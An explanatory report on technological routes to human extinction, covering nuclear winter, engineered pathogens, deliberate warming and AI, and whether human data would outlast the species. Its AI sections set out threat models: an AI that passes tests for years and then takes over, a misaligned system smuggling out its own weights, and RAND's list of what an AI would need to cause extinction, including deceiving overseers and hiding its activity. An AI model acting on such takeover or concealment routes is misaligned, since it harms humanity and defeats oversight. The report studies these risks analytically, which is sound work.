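# How technology could cause human extinction, and whether human data would outlast the species

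## What counts as human extinction, and what counts as digital residue?

Human extinction is the death of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. An asteroid, a gamma-ray burst or the slow brightening of the Sun could cause it without human involvement. Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have worried more about human-made causes, such as nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence (AI). If one of these killed everyone, a great deal of stored data would probably still exist the next day. Digital residue is the data people would leave behind, the storage media that hold it (magnetic disks, flash chips, film, glass) and the computers.

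The idea of human extinction is relatively recent. Stories about the end of the world go back to the earliest writing, but in them humanity survives somewhere, on Earth or in an afterlife. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, give several reasons why the idea of extinction by natural causes came so late. Naturalists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified bones from Siberia and North America as those of mammoths and mastodons. Until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists also didn't agree on any mechanism that could kill everyone, apart from the eventual running-down of the universe. Novelists considered technological causes earlier. A Jules Verne character imagines an immense boiler blowing up the Earth, and in 1863 Samuel Butler wrote about autonomous machines causing a catastrophe. After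 1945 the fear shifted to weapons, and in 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded a society against nuclear "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans.

### Extinction and the outcomes near it

The phrase "the end of humanity" can mean several outcomes. The broadest term for a permanent one is existential catastrophe. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the plainest case, and his clearest example comes from speculative physics. If the vacuum of space were unstable and an experiment tipped it into a lower-energy state, a bubble of destruction would expand at the speed of light and nobody could survive it. But the definition also covers some outcomes in which everyone stays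 alive. On his account, a repressive world government stable enough never to fall would count because it would prevent almost all the good things people might have done.

A disaster that humanity could recover from does not count as extinction. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, as an "endurable" risk. Such an event is usually called a global catastrophe, a term that covers any serious worldwide harm to human well-being, whether or not there are survivors who could rebuild. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that excluding recoverable disasters makes the threshold needlessly high and puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser class. The objection is fair as a point about what deserves attention, but whether anybody would be left is a separate, factual question.

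*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes two permanent outcomes that people could survive. In irreversible civilisational collapse, humans survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. Survivors of a nuclear war, for example, might farm and raise children for ten thousand years without ever rebuilding industry, because earlier generations had already extracted the coal, oil and ore within easy reach. Permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster, even to a large and rich population. Institutions hand one consequential decision after another to automated systems, each time for a decent reason, until people have no realistic way of taking the decisions back.

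These outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one does not establish another. A researcher who shows that some event would bring down every government and electricity grid has shown nothing yet about herders who never relied on either. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so an argument for extinction needs a further mechanism, one that reaches the people whom the first disaster missed. Sienicki and Sienicki put the matter in terms of conditional probability. Narrowed to extinction, their formula for any route that goes through a catastrophe is:

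P(extinction and catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(no survivors | catastrophe)

The last term is the probability that nobody survives, given that the catastrophe happens. If, for illustration, the catastrophe has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving no survivors if it does, the chance of extinction by this route is 1 in 10,000. Evidence that the catastrophe is twice as likely would only double that figure, but evidence about survivors could change it a hundredfold. Routes to extinction that don't involve the catastrophe, such as a slow loss of control, need a separate term. Multiplying the chances of escaping extinction, collapse and disempowerment doesn't give the chance of escaping all three, because a single event can cause more than one of them.

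If the last people alive were the all-male crew of a submarine, the species would have no obvious future but would not yet be extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the loss of reproductive viability from completed extinction because inferring the second from the first requires assumptions about biology and the remaining technology. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct from Being Extinct, roughly the process and the condition afterwards. The fate of human data is almost entirely a question about Being Extinct.

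Extinction is harder to define if humanity leaves successors. Torres, writing in Salon (2023), used "terminal extinction" for the case where *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and "final extinction" for the case where it also leaves no successors. In "normative extinction" there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity. An AI that killed everyone and then built its own civilisation would therefore cause terminal extinction but not final extinction. One could even argue that it had not annihilated "Earth-originating intelligent life", in Bostrom's wording, because the AI would itself be such life. But for the question of what could kill every human being, extinction should mean the end of *Homo sapiens*, even if machines survive.

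### Misuse, accident and machine design failure

This report also sorts the causes into misuse, accident and machine design failure. Misuse is harm that people intend and cause with technology that works as designed. Accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by an error, a malfunction, ignorance, or the combined effect of many separate choices. Machine design failure is harm caused by the goals or behaviour that a machine learned or its makers gave it, when the machine works competently.

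Bostrom's 2002 paper already has examples of all three, though he did not group them that way. His main categories describe how the future goes. A "bang" is sudden extinction, from an accident or a deliberate act. In a "crunch" human life continues but never reaches a more advanced, "posthuman" stage. In a "shriek" it reaches that stage in a narrow and undesirable form, and in a "whimper" a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. He listed deliberate and accidental misuse of nanotechnology as separate bangs, and between them he placed "badly programmed superintelligence", in which a machine far more intelligent than people has been given the wrong goal by its makers. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. One can call that an accident,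 since nobody wanted it, but the case for giving it a separate heading is that no part of the machine broke.

He rated accidents with self-copying machines a smaller worry than malice. Careful engineers can make such machines depend on a rare chemical or keep them in a sealed environment, but a malicious builder would have no reason to do either. He also conceded that accident and malice are hard to separate in practice. A state that keeps nuclear missiles on hair-trigger alert intends the threat, and if a war then starts by mistake, that deliberate policy is a large part of the cause.

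*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) covers only AI, and sorts systems by how they became dangerous and whether they did so before or after deployment. The examples in the grid are Yampolskiy's.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An insider sabotages the software | Designers give the system goals at odds with human values | A complete program arrives in a signal from space | A system that improves itself comes to pursue its own goals |
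| After deployment | A hacker flips a sign, and a system meant to cure cancer maximises it | The system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly | The system passes every test for years, then takes over |

The "on purpose" column roughly corresponds to misuse. The "by mistake" column includes both accidents, such as a misheard command, and design failures, such as bad goals that a system pursues well. Yampolskiy admitted that most problems fit several cells and said he had put each where it was most likely to occur. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used the grid as the initial framework for its own causal taxonomy and kept its division between risks arising before and after deployment.

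His boldest claim is that AI made malevolent on purpose is the worst danger, because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of flaw. This is a good argument about how bad a single case could be. But it doesn't show how many people want everyone dead, themselves included, and have the means to do it, so it cannot by itself rank misuse above the other headings.

A pathogen makes the difference concrete. Imagine one that could kill everybody. If a group that wants to end humanity releases it, that is misuse. If it escapes from a laboratory whose staff were working on a vaccine, that is an accident. If an AI system with some unrelated goal finds people in the way and gets the pathogen made, that is machine design failure. The victims would have the same symptoms in all three stories. Ignorance can be enough for the accidental one: Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were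 trying to design a contraceptive virus for pest control in mice and created a mousepox virus with 100% mortality. (It does not affect humans.)

Each case needs a different kind of prevention. Governments can guard against the hostile group by controlling access to dangerous materials and watching for signs of intent. That does little about the laboratory, whose staff have permission and mean well. Containment, inspection and perhaps a ban on the work help there. Neither approach changes the AI system's goals, though controls on materials might still hinder it.

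*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, applies the same reasoning. It groups risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the remedies depend on it. In misuse the adversary is the user, so the developer restricts access to dangerous capabilities, protects the model from theft and monitors for abuse. Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended, though the paper narrows it to harm that the system causes knowingly. Here the adversary is the system, so the developer tries to oversee its training better, then treats it like an untrusted insider in case that failed. The paper also lists mistakes, where the system did not know it would do harm, and structural risks, where no single agent is at fault. Both would count as accidents in the three-way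 sorting, but ordinary testing does much to prevent mistakes, while structural risks often need new norms or institutions.

Shah and colleagues note that their areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Reducing one risk can also worsen another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. This could happen because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants a pathogen.

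### What it means for data to survive

"Survival" is as ambiguous for data as it is for civilisations. Kenneth Thibodeau, who directed the electronic records archives programme at the US National Archives, addressed the problem in *The State of Digital Preservation* (2002), the proceedings of a conference held by the Council on Library and Information Resources. He argued that every digital object is three things at once: an inscription on a physical medium, a logical unit that software can process, and a conceptual object, such as a contract or a photograph, that a person understands. Nothing in the inscription itself marks a photograph as a photograph. Thibodeau printed the opening bytes of his own paper as a Word file and as a PDF, and they differ substantially, although the right software turns both into the same document. He concluded that people can preserve only the ability to reproduce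 a digital document, not the document itself as a physical thing.

Digital residue in a world without people can be divided into four layers, including whether the machine still runs. For example, a phone containing a photograph might be left in a drawer. The object survives if the phone, or at least its memory chip, remains. The recorded pattern survives if the electric charges in the chip still differ enough to tell ones from zeros. The pattern can be decoded if a reader could reconstruct the picture from those ones and zeros, which requires knowledge of the image format and, on most modern phones, an encryption key. The machine still runs if the phone has power and its hardware and software work.

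Data can be decoded only if its pattern survives, and a pattern needs a physical object to hold it. But a chip could lie in the ground long after its charges had leaked away, and whoever found a perfect string of ones and zeros might not be able to decode it. A disk in a layer of rock would therefore show only that the object had survived. A running machine is a special case because it decodes its own files, so nobody has to rediscover the format while it works.

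Decoding doesn't have to recover the original file exactly, either. The CLIR volume gives the example of the periodic table, which is older than computers. The important information is the arrangement of the elements in a grid, so any format that preserves the grid is enough.

How much of this would be left depends partly on what killed everyone. A pathogen would leave data centres standing with nobody to maintain them, while a nuclear war would probably burn many of those near cities. Vacuum decay would leave no objects at all. An AI system that had killed its makers might keep their machines running for its own purposes, or it might scrap them for materials. Bostrom noted that if a collapse fell short of extinction, plenty of preserved information about past technology could make it easier for the survivors to rebuild. After extinction, any reader would have to be a successor or a visitor,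 who might not know a human language, let alone a file format.

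## Why is it so hard to kill everyone?

A disaster could kill nearly everyone and still leave many survivors. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave 820,000, roughly the population of San Francisco. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, made a similar calculation for a hypothetical pathogen in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, May 2025).

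Each extra nine in the death rate leaves a tenth as many survivors, so a disaster that killed 99.9999 percent of people would leave 8,200 alive. If everyone had the same tiny chance of surviving, independently of everyone else, the expected number of survivors would fall below one only with ten nines (99.99999999 percent). Even then, there would be about a 56 percent chance that somebody survived.

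Real disasters, though, leave survivors in clusters rather than at random. A poison that killed every person it touched would spare everyone it never reached, so its reach matters at least as much as its lethality. Clustering also affects how survivors would fare afterwards. If the 820,000 were scattered evenly, a city of a million would have a hundred survivors and most villages would have none, and many survivors might never meet anybody else. The same number on a few farmed islands would have food, neighbours and children.

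### How few people are too few?

The minimum viable population is the smallest group that could survive and reproduce over many generations. Vermeer put it at a few thousand people in Scientific American but didn't explain the figure.

Biologists have two main ways of estimating the smallest population that can survive. The first is genetic. Ian Franklin's rule of thumb from 1980 is that a population needs 50 breeders to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short run, and 500 to keep enough variation to adapt in the long run. Those are effective population sizes, which describe an idealised population whose members all have the same chance of breeding. A real population usually has to be several times larger to hold the same variation, perhaps ten times, which would raise the 500 to about 5,000.

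The other way is to simulate births, deaths and bad years and find the starting population size that gives, say, a 99 percent chance of lasting forty generations. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook pooled published estimates for 212 species in *Minimum Viable Population Size* (2007) and got a median of about 4,200 individuals. Curtis Flather and colleagues objected in 2011 that the estimates vary too much for any single number to serve as a general rule.

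For humans, some of the most specific estimates of the minimum population come from studies of starships that would carry several generations. Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage and concluded that 98 people were enough if they followed strict rules about who could have children with whom. Cameron Smith (2014) estimated that it would take 14,000 to 44,000 people for a population to stay in good genetic health on a voyage of only about 150 years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because the researchers were asking different questions. Neither question quite matches the one here, since survivors of a catastrophe would have no mission rules and would live on a planet instead of a ship.

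At 99.99 percent lethality, the disagreement hardly matters because the 820,000 survivors would be almost twenty times Smith's upper figure. It starts to matter at 99.9999 percent, when the 8,200 survivors would be enough under Franklin's rule but not by Smith's estimate. A group below the minimum would be less likely to survive, and its chances would depend on whether its members lived near each other.

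### What protects the species, and what weakens the protection

Much of humanity's protection comes from how widely people are spread. They live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, and eat rice, cassava, fish or reindeer, so a crop disease or a regional change in climate that ruined one group would miss others. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 Oxford paper by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, adds that some people go for months without outside contact or have several years of food stored.

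Places like these are called refuges if isolation or supplies could allow their inhabitants to survive a catastrophe. How long they could survive depends largely on whether they can produce their own food. About a thousand people spend the winter in Antarctica, many of them out of reach of ships and aircraft for months, but they eat what the last ship brought. A submarine crew also relies on stored food, which would run out sooner. Tristan da Cunha, an Atlantic island more than 2,000 kilometres from its nearest inhabited neighbour, has only a couple of hundred people, but they fish and grow potatoes. They might last for generations, although their population is small even by the standard of the 50/500 rule.

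Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite two opposed views on whether purpose-built refuges would add much protection. Karim Jebari suggested isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are always occupied. Nick Beckstead argued that more shelters would help only a little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide that protection. His argument is stronger for threats that people carry, such as infections, than for a ruined climate, because islanders need sunlight and a growing season too.

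The value of a refuge depends on how a disaster would reach the last people, and the Oxford paper sorts disasters by that. Some would be everywhere at once, like a nearby gamma-ray burst, and the only suggested protection against these is settlements on other planets. Others need people to carry them, so isolation works. In a third kind, an agent (human or machine) looks for the survivors and can anticipate where they will hide. The remaining two kinds cause extinction indirectly. The environment may stop supporting human life, or the survivors may lose an ability they need, such as adapting to new conditions, and die out centuries later.

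Dependence on trade weakens the protection. A modern city without power or deliveries would soon be uninhabitable, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suspect that growing specialisation and interdependence are reducing humanity's overall resilience. People who hardly trade would lose little in a collapse, but not all isolated people are self-sufficient. Those who winter in Antarctica depend completely on deliveries.

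Several disasters at once are a more serious threat, because the first can weaken the defences against the second. The Oxford paper gives the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had sent extra traffic there, and the congestion meant that planes had to taxi along the take-off route. Neither the attack nor the congestion would have killed those passengers by itself. A similar build-up of stresses probably made some of the great mass extinctions so severe. At the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, the climate warmed while the oceans acidified and lost oxygen.

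### Multiplying three layers of defence

Resilience is the last of the three layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, and response keeps one that has started from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or ruling out a long-term recovery. Suppose terrorists plan to release an engineered virus. Arresting them beforehand is prevention, quarantines and treatments are response, and the people whom the virus never reaches are resilience. The two-factor formula for extinction had a single term for the chance of a catastrophe, and the three layers split that term in two:

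p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe eventually leaves nobody alive. If these were 1 in 5, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the probability of extinction by this route would be 1 in 5,000.

Halving any factor halves the product, so the paper recommends working on whichever factor is easiest to halve. A large asteroid, for example, would be a global catastrophe as soon as it struck, so hardly anything could reduce g. Money would be better spent on deflecting asteroids (c) or securing food supplies (e).

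The equation is exact because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures. It misleads if somebody instead multiplies each layer's average failure rate. In an invented example, there is a 1 in 10 chance of a great-power war that wrecks international cooperation, and each layer fails half the time in wartime and 1 time in 20 in peacetime. Each layer then fails 9.5 percent of the time on average, and cubing that gives about 1 in 1,200. The correct probability that all three fail is about 1 in 80, because a failure of the first layer is evidence that the war is on. Given that failure, the second layer fails 29 percent of the time, and given both failures, the third fails 46 percent of the time. Multiplying the averages understates the probability by a factor of nearly fifteen.

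Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider interactions between layers, which can help as well as harm. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment but also hinder an attacker. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which look separate may rely on the same communications or institutions, so the number of safeguards is a poor measure of safety. They also note that a policy that prevents milder catastrophes can reduce the total risk and still make survival look less likely when a catastrophe does happen, because only the worst ones remain.

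### RAND's search for a scenario

Vermeer's article describes a study in which he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to work out how an AI could get past the last layer. RAND published it in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to Scientific American, the team hypothesized that no scenario can be described in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They ignored collapse short of extinction and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

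This design is sensible because it separates the physical question from the arguments about machine motives, and one convincing scenario would be enough to refute the hypothesis. But failing to find such a scenario would prove little. The team looked at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and an AI might use something else, or several things together. "Conclusively" is also a high bar, since a scenario can be a good reason to worry even when it is far from conclusive.

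The results did not fit the hypothesis neatly. The team judged that nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors, but considered engineered pathogens a plausible threat and found that enough of certain very potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible. The technology news site The Sociable summarized the conclusion by saying that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself.

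The team concluded that the AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that the attempt would fail if any one were missing. It would have to acquire the objective of causing extinction. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it, and it would have to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed. Finally, it would have to keep operating without people, because it would still need to pursue survivors as society fell apart. Vermeer added that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but that developers might unintentionally build an AI with all four capabilities.

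The fourth requirement follows from the survivor problem, since an AI that brought down the power grid too early would also bring down its own computers. The first requirement looks too strict. In Bostrom's example, a machine turns the solar system into a calculating device and everyone dies, though nobody's death is its objective. The RAND list fits an AI that sets out to kill people better than one that, for some other purpose, takes away the conditions they need to live.

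### What if the AI is already in control?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had analysed the wrong kind of attack. It complained that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods. Its main argument was that an AI could first take control, much as conquerors do, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it wanted to. Conquerors rarely kill the whole population of a country they want. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered.

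This weakens one part of RAND's argument, because much of the difficulty in its scenarios comes from free people who notice the danger and react, for example by isolating themselves from a pandemic. A ruler with centuries to act could disarm people first, keep a record of inhabited islands, and never give anyone a reason to hide, so dispersal would protect people much less.

But the bombing of Rotterdam came on top of an invasion by a large army, which then had to occupy the country. The Dutch government went on operating from London, much of its navy kept fighting, and the occupation ended within five years. A government can surrender only for people who obey it, not for other governments or an isolated tribe that has never heard of it. So the small number of deaths per inhabitant is weak evidence of how hard it would be to control the whole world.

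A ruler that takes its time killing everyone must also stay in power. With a 1 percent chance of losing control each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. An AI might be far more stable than a human regime, since it need not age or leave a disputed succession, but that claim needs an argument, and the AI's machinery would still have to keep running. The Observatory's claim is also conditional. An AI with secure control of the world might have no reason to kill its subjects, in which case the outcome would be permanent disempowerment, not extinction.

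### One argument for each step

The Observatory's reply changes the route to extinction without supplying all of it. Sienicki and Sienicki have a method for finding the missing parts, which they call a pathway-and-barrier approach. They write out a possible route and insist that each arrow needs its own theoretical or empirical argument:

hazardous AI activity → real-world effects → large-scale spread → failure to intervene → civilisation-scale catastrophe → failure of preservation or recovery → permanent outcome

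The order isn't fixed. Some steps may happen together, and a route may start partway along.

Suppose an AI system makes an error and shuts down a regional power grid. The first step from there towards extinction is easy to defend, since power cuts have obvious effects. The second has some support. Communications run on electricity and are used to organise deliveries and repairs, so a breakdown in communications can delay the repairs needed to end it. Sienicki and Sienicki cite 2010 work by Buldyrev and colleagues, who showed that failures can cascade through models of interdependent networks. But these models don't show how far a real failure would spread, because real operators have backup generators, other suppliers and emergency procedures. Anyone arguing for the next step would have to explain why all of those failed too. Even if the whole industrial world lost power, extinction would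 still require something that killed the people who never relied on a grid.

The risk of extinction may not be negligible even though the chain is long. Adding details to a story makes that story less likely, but there are many possible stories, and blocking one leaves the others open. The steps may also share a cause, as in the wartime example, so that each failure makes the next more likely.

The same paper also describes a chain of events in which people gradually hand decisions over to machines, but that chain ends in disempowerment. To get from there to extinction, the Observatory needs one more step, in which the AI has a reason to kill people or to stop keeping them alive.

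## Could nuclear war or a deliberately altered climate kill everyone?

Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and Russia and the United States own about nine in ten of those. The total peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s. The explosions in a war between Russia and the United States using 4,400 warheads would kill about 360 million people, according to an estimate that Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues used in 2022. That is fewer than one person in twenty, so a nuclear war could come near to causing extinction only if most of the deaths came later, from its effect on the climate.

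### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter is the theory that fires started by a nuclear war would darken and cool the Earth. The heat of an explosion ignites things kilometres away, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. If a city has enough to burn, packed closely enough, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a column of hot air rises so fast that it pulls in wind from every side. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945, but Nagasaki did not.

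How long the soot stays in the air depends on how high the column carries it. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Some soot may reach the stratosphere after the column has stopped lifting it. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, a 2007 modelling study, found that sunlight heats the dark smoke and makes it rise much further. Satellites recorded this on a small scale after huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014) estimated that more than a third of the soot would still be in the stratosphere after 8.7 years, a period called its "e-folding time".

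The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly, less water evaporates, and the summer monsoons weaken. Crops then ripen late or die of cold. The soot also heats the stratosphere, and the 2014 study calculated that 20 to 50 percent of the ozone over populated areas would disappear, letting through more ultraviolet light. People starve if their stored food runs out before the harvests recover.

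Xia's team estimated how many people would starve after six hypothetical nuclear wars, each producing a different amount of soot. Five of the wars are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, the targets are in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The team put each amount of soot into a climate model and used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight in models of crops and fisheries. They then calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food.

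| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

In the smallest war, the world's harvest of the main crops falls by an average of 7 percent over five years, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes of soot, it falls by up to half. With 150 million tonnes, it falls by about 90 percent three to four years after the war, and the air over farmland is at one point nearly 15 °C colder than normal. At the coldest point of the last ice age, the world as a whole was about 5 °C colder than now. Fishing could not make up for the lost crops,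 because sea fish supply only about half a percent of people's calories.

These results are the source of the widely quoted figures of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. But the first figure applies only to the two heaviest Indian-Pakistani wars modelled. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in January 2025 that the two countries together had about 350 warheads, still too few for the 500-weapon war, and most outside estimates of their weapons' yields are well below 100 kilotons.

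The famine figures also depend on how people behave. The last column of the table assumes that all international trade in food stops, that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people, and that each country feeds as many of its people as it can while the rest get nothing. Under the most generous assumptions, in which people get all the animal feed, households waste nothing and food is shared equally worldwide, there would be enough for everybody even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Sharing on that scale is unlikely after a nuclear war, but the estimate of 2.5 billion deaths in that row depends partly on the assumption that countries won't share food.

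Xia's team left out factors that could raise or lower its estimates. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and people might grow mushrooms or seaweed. But the crop model also omits killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light and shortages of fuel or fertiliser.

### How much soot would get high enough?

All these estimates start with soot already high in the atmosphere. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, doubted that much would get there. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) modelled the smallest of these wars, with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each dropped on India and Pakistan. They simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire first, then the effect on the climate. They found small, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

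*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares their work with the 2014 study and traces the disagreement to assumptions about how much soot the fires would make and what kind of fire would follow a bomb on a crowded city. A firestorm could lift soot towards the stratosphere. A fire that spreads slowly with the wind would leave most of it lower down, where rain would remove it.

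How much a nuclear war would cool the climate may depend most on the fuel available to burn where the bombs fall. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, published in 2020 by scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, modelled the individual plumes of smoke and then fed their soot into a climate model. According to ZME Science, a popular science site, the study found that fires started by a hundred bombs would cool the world by 1 to 1.5 °C if they burned in dense city centres, but would have little or no effect if they burned in suburbs.

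The dispute is also political. If nuclear winter is real, a country could destroy its enemy without suffering any retaliation and still starve, a prospect that *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) calls "self-assured destruction". This would make a first strike pointless. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally played it down. He thinks the laboratories' interests have shaped their judgement. That is a reason to check their assumptions carefully, but the Livermore result doesn't fit the pattern neatly, and Ross accepts that the uncertainties are real.

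The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee ran no models, left out radioactive fallout, and largely avoided taking sides. As Ross summarises it, the published studies mostly agree that a lot of soot at high altitude would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether that much would get there. The committee thought the uncertainty was greatest about the fires and about how ecosystems and people would respond. For example, nobody has good data on how much burnable material modern cities contain, and the wooden cities that burned in 1945 may be poor guides to how concrete ones would burn.

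The committee also questioned the size of the wars. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals, but the committee thought they would more likely fire about half. Its own scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, less than half of Xia's 4,400. Its main recommendation was that several groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

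Later work has not settled the question. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) studies how ozone loss would affect people, but it reuses existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, so it cannot show whether those amounts are right. A United Nations scientific panel is expected to report in 2027. The Los Alamos team modelled a war with 100 small bombs, so even if everyone accepted its results, the effects of a war between Russia and the United States would remain uncertain.

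### A false alarm in 1983

A government could start such a war without meaning to. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more.

Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. Both sides were expecting the worst of each other, which made a mistake more dangerous. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, so they would have had only minutes to respond.

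Petrov told them it was a false alarm. He explained later that five missiles made no sense as the start of a war, because an American first strike would have involved hundreds. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Ground radar showed nothing, though it couldn't have detected a missile until later in its flight. By his own account, he thought the odds were about even. No missiles came. Investigators concluded that the satellites' sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flame of a rocket.

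Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack. His superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, and only the country's leaders could have ordered a launch. The incident is better evidence that a false warning can get far up the chain of command than that his report would have started a war. Such a mistake is still possible. The Stockholm institute estimated that about 2,100 warheads were on high alert at the start of 2025, ready for launch at short notice.

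### Would a nuclear war leave survivors?

The RAND team that looked for ways an AI could kill everyone ruled out nuclear war as a method more firmly than the others. It considered several ways AI might cause a nuclear war, from faked warning data to direct control of the launch systems, and "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to its report as quoted by The Sociable.

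Michael Vermeer gave physical reasons in Scientific American to doubt that nuclear war could kill everyone. The explosions could not reach such a scattered population, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even if an AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. A smaller catastrophe than the asteroid could still kill every human, but small mammals and birds survived the asteroid without stored food or planning.

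The best argument that some people would survive comes from the pessimists' model. Xia's figures cover a population of 6.7 billion, the number alive in 2010 in the countries studied. If 5.3 billion of them had no food after two years, about 1.4 billion would still be eating, or about 1 billion if all the people killed by the explosions came from that group. The number would probably keep falling, because the harvests are worst in the third and fourth years. But a tenth of the normal harvest could still feed hundreds of millions of people, thousands of times more than the highest estimate of a minimum viable population.

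Many of the survivors would be in the Southern Hemisphere. In the model, Australia's wheat does fairly well even with 150 million tonnes of soot, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both would probably receive many refugees, and both rely on imported fuel and machinery, so life there could become very hard. Humans would go extinct only if something also killed the Australians, the New Zealanders and the Pacific islanders who fish.

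A second disaster might kill the survivors. RAND's report, as quoted by The Sociable, warns that a much smaller population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", and that a pathogen would not need to kill more than 99 percent of people to cause extinction if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the survivors' towns. Nuclear war is more dangerous as a way of removing the defences against another threat than as a cause of extinction by itself.

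### Heating the planet on purpose

RAND came to the opposite conclusion about warming. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would leave people nowhere on Earth to live. RAND's report calls this scenario "a true extinction threat" and a possible counterexample to the team's starting hypothesis. The report also says that AI's role in the scenario is unclear, since a human group with the same aim would face much the same task.

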